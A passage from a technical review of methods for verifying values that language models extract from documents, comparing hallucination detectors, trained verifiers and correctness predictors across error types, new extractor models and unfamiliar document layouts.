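Barrow and colleagues do not break down their results by kind of error, so most of the evidence on individual kinds comes from other tasks.

### Invented values and misplaced ones

Invented names and numbers are the easiest errors to detect. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026) tested how well large models detect errors in question answering and dialogue summaries in several languages. In every setting, the models detected wrong entities (such as names) more easily than wrong relations between entities, and wholly false sentences were the hardest to detect.

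The verifier has to read the source text. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs*, built a very fast scorer that does not read the source and rates the words of an answer mainly by how rare they are in Wikipedia. On news summaries with human-labelled errors, it reached an AUROC of 0.646 for names that did not occur in the article and 0.562 for names swapped with others. It did no better than chance on errors about what a pronoun refers to. This fits Kotte's finding that a verifier given only the answer is of little use.

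When a document is long, the verifier's input may be cut off before the relevant passage. Faujdar and Kadvani tested their encoder on HaluEval, a benchmark of correct answers and plausible false ones written by ChatGPT. For summaries, the encoder read only the first 800 characters of articles with a median length of 3,458, and its AUROC was 0.567. Reading 1,600 characters raised this to 0.629, but reading 3,200 lowered it to 0.577 because the text was then longer than the model was configured for. Splitting the article into pieces and checking each summary sentence against every piece gave 0.683 but took about twenty times the computation. SafePassage avoids this extra computation because its extractor has already selected a short passage.

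The same encoder scored 0.795 on the question-answering part of HaluEval, but this score is weak evidence that it can check facts. The correct answers are usually a name or a number, while the false ones are full sentences. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin found that answer length alone gives an AUROC of 0.965 on this part of the benchmark, higher than that of any detector Faujdar and Kadvani tested.

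Real values in the wrong field are harder to catch, because a search for the value in the document succeeds. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) gives the example of an illness that affected 95 passengers and 5 crew, 100 people in all. The model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew", and both numbers occur in the source. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) says the main limit of detectors that look for invented names is that a sentence can connect two real things wrongly without containing a false name.

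Large models miss such errors too. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review protocol* (2025), researchers took a table of data extracted from published studies and swapped the entries of two columns and also swapped rows, which put wrong values in 40 cells. They then asked a large model to check the table. The model reported none of the 40 errors and cited page numbers as evidence that the cells were right. It also approved nine of ten wrong publication dates, so it was a poor checker in general, and its failure to catch the misplaced values may be due more to that model and prompt than to the type of error.

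SafePassage includes the field name in the statement that the verifier checks, so that the verifier can catch values entered in the wrong field. If the extractor enters a claimant as the judge, and the passage reads "the claimant" followed by the name, the passage contradicts the statement. However, the extraction prompt asks for a passage with only one or two words around the value. If a decision gives a person's role in a heading several lines above the name, the verifier won't see it. Longer passages should help here.

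### Formats, outside facts and conventions

SafePassage's verifier receives both "january 17, 2012" and "2012-01-17", so it can learn what a correct conversion looks like. For dates and amounts, an ordinary program can often check the conversion more reliably. Neither can determine from the passage alone whether 06/05/2024 is in May or June, because that depends on the country or on other dates in the document.

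Some format errors can be recognized only by knowing what the database expects. *Who Fails Where?* (2026) compared a 20-billion-parameter open model with a human at extracting data from ultrasound reports. The model got 97.3 percent of dates and 92.7 percent of numbers right. Many of its errors in these fields were omissions or measurements not fully split into the separate fields for each dimension. The human also read three-dimensional measurements correctly but failed to split them across three fields. A verifier that compares such an entry with the report will find the full measurement in the report and may accept the entry, unless the verifier's training labels include this mistake.

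The system has to look something up to catch errors that need outside knowledge. *HALLMARK* (2026) sorts 14 kinds of false citation by how much effort they take to detect. A program can check a year or a document identifier in one step, but detecting that a real paper is cited with the wrong authors or journal takes more work. A small encoder retains a few such facts from its original training, but a company can't rely on them.

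An error in the source differs from an extraction error because the extractor has copied the value correctly. If the photographer typed ISO 400 by mistake, the caption still contains 400, and a good verifier will give that value a high score. Finding this kind of error requires comparing the value with other data, for example by checking that the lines of an invoice add up to its total.

Part of the encoder's advantage over GPT-4.1 may come from learning the annotators' labelling rule. In one of SafePassage's examples of bad grounding, the extractor gave "Canada" as a place and copied "refugee protection division" as its evidence. The tribunal is Canadian, so a judge model with that background information might accept the value, but the human labels train the encoder to reject it. Learning this rule is useful to a company that wants it applied, but it does not make the encoder better at interpreting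 text.

Even careful human labels miss many errors. *Retromorphic Testing* compared RAGTruth's annotations with a revised version and found that they differ on 1,546 answers. In 676 of these, the original annotators marked no errors and the revision marks at least one. Of the 3,540 errors newly marked in the revision, 39 percent are generalisations that go beyond the source and 25 percent are inconsistencies in numbers or logic. A verifier trained on the original labels has learned to accept these errors. Rathmayr and colleagues point out that RAGTruth's training and test sets follow the same annotation convention, so a high test score can't show whether a detector has learned what the source supports or only what the annotators tended to mark.

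### Missing values

A verifier v(x, y) can score only the candidates y that it is given, so it can't catch omissions. Suppose a refugee decision names three organisations and the extractor returns two. The verifier may correctly score both at 0.99, but it never receives the third, so no threshold can recover it. The AUROC doesn't measure this loss either, because it is calculated only on proposed values. Barrow and colleagues therefore present SafePassage as a way to raise precision and leave recall to future work.

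A missing value is easier to catch in a field that takes exactly one value, because the verifier can score null as a candidate. A verifier that reads the whole Canon caption can give "aperture: null" a low score, although it can't supply f/2.8. SafePassage's verifier could not do this, because it reads only the passage that the extractor copied, and a null has no such passage.

Large judges have the same weakness, although they read the whole text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judge designs on pairs of AI-written notes of recorded medical consultations. The notes in each pair differed in one planted error. When the error was an added or altered statement, the judges scored the flawed note lower in 79 to 94 percent of pairs, counting ties as half. When it was an omission, they did so in 50 to 63 percent, where 50 is chance. *Judging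 Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked models to review lists of acceptable answers, and the models caught planted extra items six to seven times as often as planted omissions. The paper's explanation is that a reviewer can challenge an item on the list, but to notice a missing one, the reviewer has to work out what the list should contain.

Fox and colleagues got better results with a system that first lists the facts in the consultation and then checks whether each one appears in the note. It flagged 24.6 percent of the notes with omissions and 2.7 percent of the complete ones. A single prompt that told the model to follow the same procedure flagged 36.9 and 6.2 percent, respectively. Most notes with omissions still went unflagged, but the approach suits a small verifier because each check concerns a definite item. For dates and amounts, a simple pattern search could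 list every candidate in the document, and the verifier could score each one for each field.

A large model can also propose the extra candidates. In *Self-Verification Improves Few-Shot Clinical Information Extraction* (Gero, Singh and colleagues, 2023), one model extracted medication names, looked for any it had missed, found evidence for each and then removed those without support. Looking for omissions raised recall from 0.928 to 0.946 but lowered precision from 0.929 to 0.881. Adding the removal step raised precision to 0.942 but brought recall back down to 0.928, so the gain in recall was lost. The search for omissions helped more when the task was to assign diagnosis codes to long hospital records, where the full procedure raised recall from 0.448 to 0.498 and F1 from 0.487 to 0.533. A trained verifier could take over the removal step, and a better one would keep more of the recovered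 values.

### A verifier that names what is missing

In *PiVe*, Han, Collier and colleagues (2023) trained a small model to supply items missing from an extractor's output. The extractor, gpt-3.5-turbo, turned a text into a list of triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as a person, "date of birth" and a date. It often left triples out. The verifier, T5-Large, generates text, so it can write out a missing triple instead of just returning a score.

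Han and colleagues made the training data from texts with complete lists of triples. They deleted one triple from some lists and trained the verifier to write the missing triple, or "Correct" if the list was intact. They got 110,000 training examples for the largest data set this way, without having to collect the extractor's real mistakes.

In use, the verifier takes the text and the extractor's list as input and outputs a missing triple. The system adds this triple to the prompt and runs gpt-3.5-turbo again, repeating until the verifier finds nothing missing or the system reaches a fixed limit. On the largest data set, three rounds raised the F1 for exactly matching triples from 13.5 to 20.2. With a much larger verifier, Flan-T5-XXL, the F1 reached 23.1. On the other two data sets, the F1 rose by only about one point, from 17.3 to 18.6 and from 20.1 to 21.1.

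The system can also add the verifier's triples to the list directly, without calling gpt-3.5-turbo again. On the largest data set, this gave an F1 of 18.6 with T5-Large and added about 6 minutes to a 36-minute run, while repeated prompting added 20 minutes. Prompting the extractor again worked better, probably because it sometimes corrected other mistakes while rewriting its list. In one case it changed "birth year" to "date of birth", the name the data set uses, although the verifier had not flagged this.

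PiVe only partly solves the problem of omissions. The scores stay very low, partly because they require an exact match with each data set's names for relations. Some of the gain may come from the verifier supplying the right names rather than finding facts the extractor missed. The deleted triples were also mostly random, while real extractors tend to miss particular kinds of fact. Han and colleagues allowed for this by also deleting triples whose subject and object do not appear in the text, which they had seen large models miss.

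PiVe's verifier also takes more labeling work to train than SafePassage's. Right-or-wrong marks are enough for SafePassage's verifier, but PiVe's needs texts paired with complete, correct lists of what should be extracted, which a company could use to fine-tune a small extractor instead. Like a rewriter, PiVe's verifier can introduce new errors.

### Asking the extractor about its answer

A verifier that reads only the text and the value misses any signs of the extractor's uncertainty. In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries* (NeurIPS 2025), Sam, Finzi and Kolter collected this information with about 50 yes-or-no questions. After the model answered, they asked it questions such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" and recorded the probability of "yes" for each. A linear classifier then used these probabilities and a few other measures of the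 model's confidence to predict whether the answer was right.

The combined responses were far more informative than the response to a single direct question about confidence. The table gives the AUROC on GSM8K, the school maths problems, and on a set of programming problems. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much they differ in meaning, was the strongest of the other methods in three of the four cases.

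| Task and model | One confidence question | Semantic entropy | Follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, GPT-3.5 | 0.453 | 0.750 | 0.775 |
| Maths, GPT-4o-mini | 0.547 | 0.555 | 0.732 |
| Programming, GPT-3.5 | 0.424 | 0.535 | 0.680 |
| Programming, GPT-4o-mini | 0.522 | 0.560 | 0.792 |

If an API does not return token probabilities, the user can ask each question several times and count the answers. In a test with GPT-3.5, this lowered the AUROC by less than two points.

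For extraction, these answers might help when the text doesn't settle the matter, as with an ambiguous date or a fact from outside the document. They can't reveal a mistake in the source, and they are unlikely to help when the extractor confidently follows the wrong convention. Sam and colleagues did not compare their classifier with one that reads the question and the answer, so their results don't show how much the follow-up questions would add to a text verifier.

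The questions are also expensive when the document is long. Asking 50 questions about one field of a 2,000-token invoice sends 100,000 tokens to the API. At the price Shi and colleagues paid, that would cost 10 cents if the provider charges for the invoice's tokens with every question. Repeated sampling would multiply the cost.

A company can also use the internal activations of an open model on its own hardware to check answers. Rathmayr and colleagues ran such a model on the source, the question and the finished answer without generating any text. They averaged its activations over the words of the answer and trained a linear classifier on these averages, using 15,090 labelled answers from RAGTruth. The AUROC was between 0.879 and 0.894 for four open models, compared with at most 0.728 when the same models were asked directly whether the answer was supported. Averaging the best classifier's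 score with LettuceDetect's raised the AUROC to 0.924, so each detects errors that the other misses. The gain was largest on summaries, where the wording of an unsupported claim often stays close to the source. The smallest of the four models has 3 billion parameters and takes 60 milliseconds per answer on a data-centre GPU. Combining its classifier with LettuceDetect still gave an AUROC of 0.915.

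## Experiments on models the verifier was not trained on

A company may switch extractors because the provider retires a model or a cheaper one appears. Whether a value is correct doesn't depend on which model proposed it, so in theory the company can keep its verifier, as long as the new model makes mistakes like those in the verifier's training data. Several experiments have tested this on real models, but only one tested it on extraction.

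### PromptPort's two tests

Kotte trained two more verifiers, each on the answers of four of the six models, and ran PromptPort with all six models as before. In the table, the number in brackets is each held-out model's own F1 after clean-up.

| Training models | Held-out models | F1 of the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| All six | None | 0.890 |
| Gemma-2B, Gemma-9B, Qwen-7B, Mistral-7B | Phi-3 (0.398), StableLM (0.312) | 0.874 |
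| Gemma-2B, Mistral-7B, Phi-3, StableLM | Gemma-9B (0.745), Qwen-7B (0.588) | 0.884 |

The best single model scores 0.745, so the two verifiers keep 89 and 96 percent of the full verifier's gain over that model. Kotte concludes that the verifier learns signals of correctness that transfer between models.

These tests are weaker than they look, because the verifier was trained on four of the six models in the pool. In the first test, the other two models are among the weakest, and the system would probably lose little by ignoring them. The verifier could judge their values quite badly without hurting the results much, as long as it seldom scored a wrong one high enough to replace a value from Gemma-9B.

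The second test is harder because PromptPort starts from the values of Gemma-9B, the strongest single model, so the verifier has to score an unfamiliar model on every field. But the verifier was trained on Gemma-2B, which comes from the same family and may make similar mistakes. The familiar models can also keep the verifier's errors from affecting the output. If the verifier wrongly rejects Gemma-9B's ISO of 400 but accepts the same value from Mistral-7B, the output is still correct.

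Oddly, the system lost more F1 when the weak models were held out. The difference of 0.010 is too large to be chance in a test sample of 224,076 fields, but it might come from variation between training runs, and Kotte reports no repeated runs. The weak models may matter more because they supply more of the mistakes. If F1 is roughly the share of values that are correct, Phi-3 and StableLM produce about 42 percent of the wrong values in the full training data, and Gemma-9B and Qwen-7B about 22 percent. A verifier trained on fewer kinds of mistake will probably accept more mistakes.

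### A test with only unseen models

A cleaner test would hold out a whole model family at a time, for example by removing both Gemma models from the training data together. It would then score the held-out models' values one by one, with no other candidates to fall back on. The results to report are the AUROC, the base rate, and the false acceptance rate at a threshold chosen in advance on the models the verifier was trained on.

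The test also needs a second verifier, trained on the held-out model's own outputs. The difference in performance between the two verifiers is what the company loses by not retraining. It would help to report results separately for wrong values that none of the training models proposed for the same caption, since the old verifier is most likely to accept these.

This would take little compute on PromptPort, because Kotte stored all the models' outputs and one training run takes about two hours. The six models belong to five families, so training one held-out verifier per family would take about ten hours on one GPU. The comparison verifiers would take about another ten.

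### One predictor for many models

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran a test much like this one, but on exam questions. Their predictor is Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned with LoRA. They give it a question, the name of the model that answered, and the answer, and they ask it whether the answer is correct. The score is the probability it assigns to "yes".

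The questions came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. Eight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, answered them in free text, and a judge model with access to the correct answers labelled each response. This gave roughly 10,000 training examples per model. Xiao and colleagues trained one general predictor on all eight sets. For comparison, they trained specific predictors, each from the same Qwen3-8B but on only one model's answers.

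They then tested the general predictor on two models that had contributed nothing to its training data, using about 3,500 new questions.

| Answers from | Predictor | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Specific to Phi-3-mini | 0.787 | 0.026 | 0.853 |
| Phi-3-mini | General | 0.800 | 0.017 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B | Specific to Qwen3-32B | 0.873 | 0.022 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B | General | 0.871 | 0.029 | 0.877 |

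The general predictor was slightly more accurate than the specific one on Phi-3-mini, by about 46 answers. On Qwen3-32B the two were about equally accurate, with a difference of about 7 answers. Phi-3-mini is the better test because the training data included Qwen3-8B, a smaller model from the same family as Qwen3-32B.

The general predictor was trained on about eight times as many labelled answers as each specific one, so the result doesn't mean that an answer from another model is as useful for training as one from the model in question. But the comparison is relevant to a company that has many labels from old extractors and few or none from the new one. On this evidence, the company could keep its verifier with almost no loss in performance.

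The accuracies are less impressive compared with the base rates. For example, Gemma3-27B answered 78.8 percent of the questions correctly, so predicting that every answer was correct would give an accuracy of 0.788. The general predictor's accuracy on the same answers was 0.836.

### What the predictor relies on

Xiao and colleagues trained predictors on less of the input to find out which parts matter. The table shows results for answers from Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models used to train the general predictor.

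| Input | Accuracy, specific | Accuracy, general | AUROC, specific | AUROC, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.704 | 0.720 | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and chosen option | 0.745 | 0.789 | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full answer | 0.792 | 0.820 | 0.857 | 0.890 |

Given only the question, the general predictor gets nearly three-quarters of the way from chance to its final AUROC. It has learned which questions language models tend to get wrong. This helps in deciding which fields a person should check, but not in choosing between two answers to the same question. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) similarly concludes that much of what predictors of program correctness recognise is the problem rather than the candidate program.

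Adding the chosen option raised the general predictor's accuracy by 6.9 points and the specific predictor's by 4.1. Xiao and colleagues attribute these gains to the predictor's knowledge of the subject, which it can apply to any model's answer. In another of their experiments, knowing the subject mattered more than being the model that gave the answer. Qwen2.5-72B learned to predict whether Llama3-70B's answers were right with 84.4 percent accuracy, while Llama3-70B reached only 80.7 percent after the same training.

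The wording of the full answer added another 3.1 points for the general predictor and 4.7 for the specific one. "I believe the answer is 4" may reflect less confidence than "4". An extracted date or amount has almost no wording, so a verifier for extraction cannot use this clue. The middle row of the table is probably the closest comparison for such a verifier.

The model's name helped a little. When Xiao and colleagues removed it from the general predictor that is given only the question and the chosen option, accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.763 and AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847. It still did better than the specific predictor. PromptPort's verifier is never given a name, so it has no such benefit to lose when the extractor changes.

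### From exam questions to trivia

The general predictor transferred less well to new questions than to new models. Xiao and colleagues applied the version trained on MMLU to answers from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions without answer options.

| Predictor, tested on TriviaQA | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, trained on TriviaQA | 0.844 | 0.023 | 0.895 |
| General, trained on MMLU | 0.828 | 0.105 | 0.896 |
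| General, after recalibration | 0.844 | 0.031 | 0.896 |

The general predictor ranked the trivia answers as well as a predictor trained on them, as measured by AUROC, but its probabilities were off by more than ten points on average. To correct them, Xiao and colleagues used 5 percent of the TriviaQA data, or roughly 700 answers, to fit a smooth curve from the predictor's score to the observed share of correct answers. This lowered the ECE to 0.031 and closed the gap in accuracy without training the predictor further.

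Training on both data sets from the start also raised accuracy and AUROC slightly on each, although it made calibration on TriviaQA a little worse.

It's uncertain how much of this applies to a small extraction verifier. Qwen3-8B is about 120 times as large as the DistilBERT model in PromptPort, and it can probably answer many of the exam questions itself. DistilBERT stores far less knowledge, so it has to rely on comparing the extracted value with the text. That may be enough for camera captions, where the answer is in the text, but Xiao and colleagues did not test extraction.

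Their closest experiment used Spider, a benchmark in which a model turns a question about a database into an SQL query. The general predictor was again more accurate than the specific ones, at 0.805 against 0.766 for Qwen2.5-7B's queries and 0.898 against 0.873 for Llama 3.1 8B's. But its training data included outputs from both models, so the experiment doesn't test how well it works on unseen models.

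Some evidence suggests that much smaller predictors can transfer between models. *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access* (2024) trained logistic regressions, which add up weighted features, to predict whether a black-box model's response was correct. A regression trained on one model's responses also worked well on other models' responses to the same data set.

### Checking programs learned from GPT-4.1

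A verifier can also be an ordinary program. In *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026), a language model writes short Python functions that check properties of an answer, such as whether its parts agree. The system tests a set of functions on labelled answers, shows the language model examples of the errors, and prompts it for a better set. After 20 rounds, the system keeps the best set, which contains one to six functions.

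Pezeshkpour and Hruschka developed the checks on answers from GPT-4.1 and then applied them unchanged to answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They did this five times, each time with a different language model writing the checks, and the table shows the averages. F1 here measures how well the checks predict which answers are correct, from 0 to 100.

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-4.1 answers | Gemini answers |
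|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Competition maths | 68.2 | 74.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 57.6 | 58.3 |
| IFBench | Following instructions | 54.9 | 52.5 |
| ComplexFuncBench | Function calls | 76.6 | 55.0 |

The scores behind the averages vary widely. On the maths problems, the score for checks written by Gemini 3.1 Flash rose from 51.5 on GPT-4.1's answers to 91.6 on Gemini's, while the score for those written by Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 73.1 to 53.3. In 14 of the 20 combinations, the score was lower on the new model's answers.

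Of the four tasks, function calling is the closest to extraction, because the model has to fill named arguments with the right values. On this task, all five sets of checks did worse on Gemini's answers. Two of them scored exactly 49.7. A program that gave every answer the same verdict would score about the same if 99 percent of Gemini's answers had the same label and F1 is an average over the correct and the wrong class. If so, the drop depends on very few answers and may not mean much.

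Some checks, such as rejecting 31 February as an invoice date, don't depend on which model extracted the data. But a set of checks tuned to one model's mistakes can miss another's, just as a neural verifier can.

### Does each new model require retraining?

In *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, Goh and Mueller (2026) write that trained error detectors "need to be retrained whenever new LLMs are released", because new models make different errors that are harder to detect. They report no experiment to support this. They work at Cleanlab and are arguing for their own method, which prompts a large model to score the output and needs no training.

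The best evidence for their view comes from *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025), in which Singh, Xu and colleagues sorted nine open models into a weak group and a strong group. The weak models, which were mostly older, solved 17 to 26 percent of a set of olympiad-style maths problems, and the strong models solved 42 to 50 percent. The researchers then trained judges with 8 to 24 billion parameters on answers from one group and tested them on answers from the other. Each test item paired a correct answer with a wrong one from the same model, and the judge had to pick the correct one.

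On the maths problems, every judge trained on the weak group's answers did worse on the strong group's. Part of this loss came from outdated training data, since judges retrained on the strong group's answers did consistently better on them. Strong models' answers may also be harder to judge. Judges trained on strong models' answers lost little on weak ones, and some did better than judges trained on the weak answers. Training an old judge further on new answers gave the most balanced results.

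This seems to contradict Xiao and colleagues, whose predictor needed no retraining. One likely reason is the choice of new models. Xiao and colleagues' training data included answers from 70-billion-parameter models, so neither Phi-3-mini nor Qwen3-32B was much more capable than the models it covered. Singh and colleagues deliberately tested on models much better than any in the judge's training data. The theory predicts both results, since it guarantees transfer only where the training data covered the new model's kinds of error. The tasks also differ. Singh and colleagues' judges had to choose between answers to the same question, so recognising hard questions did not improve their scores.

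This suggests that a company would do better to train its verifier on the strongest extractors it can afford, even if it plans to use a cheaper one. PromptPort's first test is a reason to include some weak extractors too, so that the training data contains a wider variety of mistakes.

### Stronger models and false acceptances

Goh and Mueller's claim that newer models' errors are harder to detect has good support. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval, again using the benchmark's own tests as the verifier. The tests accepted 1.5 percent of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31 percent of those from GPT-4o. More accurate models almost always had higher false acceptance rates, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

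This is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that among programs that pass the tests, fewer are wrong when the model is strong. A strong model's wrong programs pass the tests more often, but it writes far fewer of them. Suppose that the tests pass every correct program, and that Vicuna-7B solves 10 percent of the exercises and GPT-4o 90 percent. Of every 1,000 programs from Vicuna-7B, 100 are correct and about 14 wrong ones pass, so 12 percent of the accepted programs are wrong. For GPT-4o, 900 are correct and 31 wrong ones pass, so 3 percent of the accepted programs are wrong.

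LLM judges have the same difficulty. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to questions in maths, general knowledge and logic. When the answers came from a stronger model, the judges rejected a much smaller share of the wrong ones and accepted only a slightly larger share of the correct ones. A verifier therefore adds less to a strong model. With GPT-4o as the judge for both, Gemma2-9B closed 75.7 percent of its gap with the larger Gemma2-27B.

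Iyengar's most useful result for this dispute concerns verifiers that return a score. Unlike the fixed verdict of unit tests, a score lets a company choose the threshold for accepting a solution. Iyengar compared the scores that 19 reward models gave to maths solutions by Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the 70B model's wrong solutions than of the 8B model's. Iyengar then set the threshold separately for each Llama model, so that 90 percent of that model's correct solutions passed. With these thresholds, only 9 of the 19 accepted more of the 70B model's wrong solutions, about what chance would give.

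The stronger model's solutions had received higher scores whether they were right or wrong, and the reward models could still tell right solutions from wrong ones about as well as before. In such a case the company needs a new threshold but not a new verifier. But Iyengar tested only two models from one family on one kind of problem, and Singh and colleagues' judges did get worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, which a new threshold cannot fix.

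A better extractor's higher base rate of correct values allows a lower threshold, but the verifier also gives the extractor's wrong values higher scores, which requires a higher threshold. Nobody can tell in advance which effect will be larger, so the new threshold has to be set by measurement. Iyengar advises measuring the verifier again whenever the generator changes.

### The cost of switching extractors

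Goh and Mueller object that trained detectors require intensive labelling and the computing equipment of a large language model. This objection is fair for a detector with billions of parameters but weaker for a small verifier, since PromptPort's verifier trains in two hours on one GPU.

A company that kept a set of documents with their correct values can label the new extractor's output automatically, so it pays only for the API calls. A company whose reviewers only marked the old extractor's values right or wrong can reuse those marks where the new extractor returns the same values, but has to check the rest by hand.

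In either case, the first step is to score a few hundred labelled values from the new extractor with the old verifier. If the AUROC has not dropped, a new threshold is enough. With 200 correct values, the company can set it to accept 90 percent of correct values, to within about four points. It also needs wrong values to estimate the false acceptance rate. At 95 percent accuracy, 400 values contain only about 20 errors, and if the verifier accepts 4 of them, the true false acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 6 to 44 percent. A company that has just switched to a much more accurate extractor may therefore have to label thousands of values to find out whether its verifier still works.

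## Experiments on new kinds of document

A company that never changes its extractor will still receive documents unlike those in its verifier's training data, such as invoices from a new supplier with a different layout. *VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of this shift. The study used Gemini 3 Flash, accessed only through its API, as the extractor and trained a verifier for it on invoices and other business pages. The verifier worked well on more pages of the same kinds but much worse on two kinds of form absent from its training data.

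### Two probabilities for every field

Gemini 3 Flash takes the image of a page and returns a value for each requested field. Qwen3-VL-4B, an open vision model with 4 billion parameters, then takes the page and the values and returns the coordinates of a box around each value. A small scoring network estimates two probabilities for each field, one that the value is right and one that the box is right. A value is right if it matches the label, ignoring capitalization and spaces. A box is right if its overlap with the true box is at least 40 percent of the total area covered by the two boxes.

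The second probability is useful because a reviewer or auditor will look at the box to check the value, and the locating model can mark a different amount on the page even when the extractor returns the correct invoice total.

The scoring network uses four groups of features.

| Group | What it measures | Numbers per field |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | How confident the locating model was in the coordinates it wrote, with flags for a missing value or box | 6 |
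| Internal states | The locating model's activations at two layers, averaged over those coordinates | 2 × 2,560 |
| Region features | The visual encoder's representation of the area inside the box | 2,560 |
| Text check | How closely the text inside the box matches the value, and in how many places the value occurs | 2 |

The text check uses optical character recognition (OCR), separate software that turns the page image into text.

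Harikrishnan and colleagues trained the scoring network on 75,469 fields from two document collections and tested it on 15,291 fields from other documents in the same collections. They also tested it on two unfamiliar kinds of document, notices of large shareholdings (6,229 fields from the Form-NLU data set) and registration forms for foreign agents (501 fields from the VRDU data set).

Each test ran twice, once with the locating model as published and once after LoRA fine-tuning on 10,500 documents with marked locations. Tuning raised the share of fields with a correct box from 42 to 85 percent on familiar documents, from 2 to 59 percent on Form-NLU, and from 42 to 70 percent on VRDU. Gemini's values were the same in both runs.

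### Internal states and the text check

With the untuned locating model, token probabilities alone gave an AUROC of 0.730 for values on familiar documents. Adding the internal states and region features raised it to 0.914. For boxes, the AUROC rose from 0.681 to 0.906. Most of the improvement came from the internal states, since leaving out the region features changed the AUROC by at most 0.010.

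The internal states contain information about the value even when the locating model marks the wrong place. On the 8,854 familiar fields with a wrong box, the AUROC for values was still 0.918.

The table gives the AUROCs with the tuned locating model. Each of the middle two columns is for the token probabilities plus one other kind of evidence. In this table, internal states include the region features.

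| Target and documents | Token probabilities | With text check | With internal states | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value, familiar | 0.793 | 0.906 | 0.924 | 0.940 |
| Value, Form-NLU | 0.531 | 0.614 | 0.591 | 0.611 |
| Value, VRDU | 0.699 | 0.769 | 0.814 | 0.783 |
| Box, familiar | 0.759 | 0.797 | 0.861 | 0.867 |
| Box, Form-NLU | 0.644 | 0.778 | 0.598 | 0.636 |
| Box, VRDU | 0.714 | 0.765 | 0.697 | 0.739 |

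For boxes, the internal states were the most useful addition on familiar documents but harmful on both kinds of form. A company with no labels for a new form would do better to leave them out when it scores boxes. The text check added only 0.038 on familiar documents, but 0.134 on Form-NLU and 0.051 on VRDU.

For values, internal states kept part of their advantage over token probabilities after the shift, although the paper's abstract says the advantage does not survive. The gain fell from 0.131 to 0.060 on Form-NLU but only to 0.115 on VRDU. With the untuned model, it fell from 0.184 to about 0.1 on both. The larger problem on Form-NLU is that no combination of features exceeded 0.622 for values, with or without tuning, so the verifier barely distinguished right values from wrong ones.

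Locating the value doesn't cause this failure. Harikrishnan and colleagues also asked the untuned Qwen model whether each value was correct, without asking where it was, and trained a scoring network on the model's internal states at its answer. The network's AUROC was 0.929 on familiar documents but 0.501, about chance level, on Form-NLU. The model's own yes-or-no answer, which required no extra training, reached 0.655 there.

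A much simpler system with no vision model did surprisingly well on the same forms. It searches the OCR text for the extracted value and scores the match with nine numbers, such as how often the value occurs on the page. At a threshold of 0.50 on Form-NLU, it accepted 87 percent of values, and 84.6 percent of those were right. The full system accepted 74 percent, and 81.7 percent of those were right. Form-NLU suits a text search because the values are printed exactly as they appear in the labels. At a threshold of 0.90 on familiar documents, the simple system accepted only 13 percent of values, while the full system accepted 45 percent with higher precision.

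In *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar change in which signals work best. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model to find names in company filings and used its own token probabilities to detect its errors. On filings, the probability of the whole output was the best signal, with an AUROC of 0.839. On tweets, its AUROC fell to 0.626, while the AUROC for the probability of just the words in the name fell only from 0.801 to 0.721. Most tokens in the output are JSON punctuation, which the model writes with near-certainty on any text. On the tweets, about 95 percent of the model's outputs contained an error, and none of the signals was good enough to separate out a usefully large group of correct ones.

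### A signal that moved

Training on familiar documents could fail on new forms, either because the internal states no longer contain the information or because they encode it differently. Harikrishnan and colleagues tested this with linear classifiers, which give each feature a single weight. They compressed the internal states to 64 numbers and fitted one classifier on familiar documents and another on Form-NLU.

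With the tuned locating model, the classifier fitted on familiar documents had an AUROC of 0.493 for boxes on Form-NLU. A classifier fitted on Form-NLU, using the same layer of the same model, reached 0.911 on fields left out of its fitting, so the layer still contained the information needed to check the boxes. The cosine between the two classifiers' weights, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was −0.06. For the text check, the cosine was 0.90, and the results were almost the same whichever documents supplied the labels (0.797 against 0.799).

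This supports their conclusion that the signal moved rather than being lost, though they note that the measurements do not prove that the movement caused the verifier's failure. Fine-tuning seems to have made the movement worse, since the classifier trained on familiar documents still scored 0.846 on Form-NLU when used with the untuned locating model.

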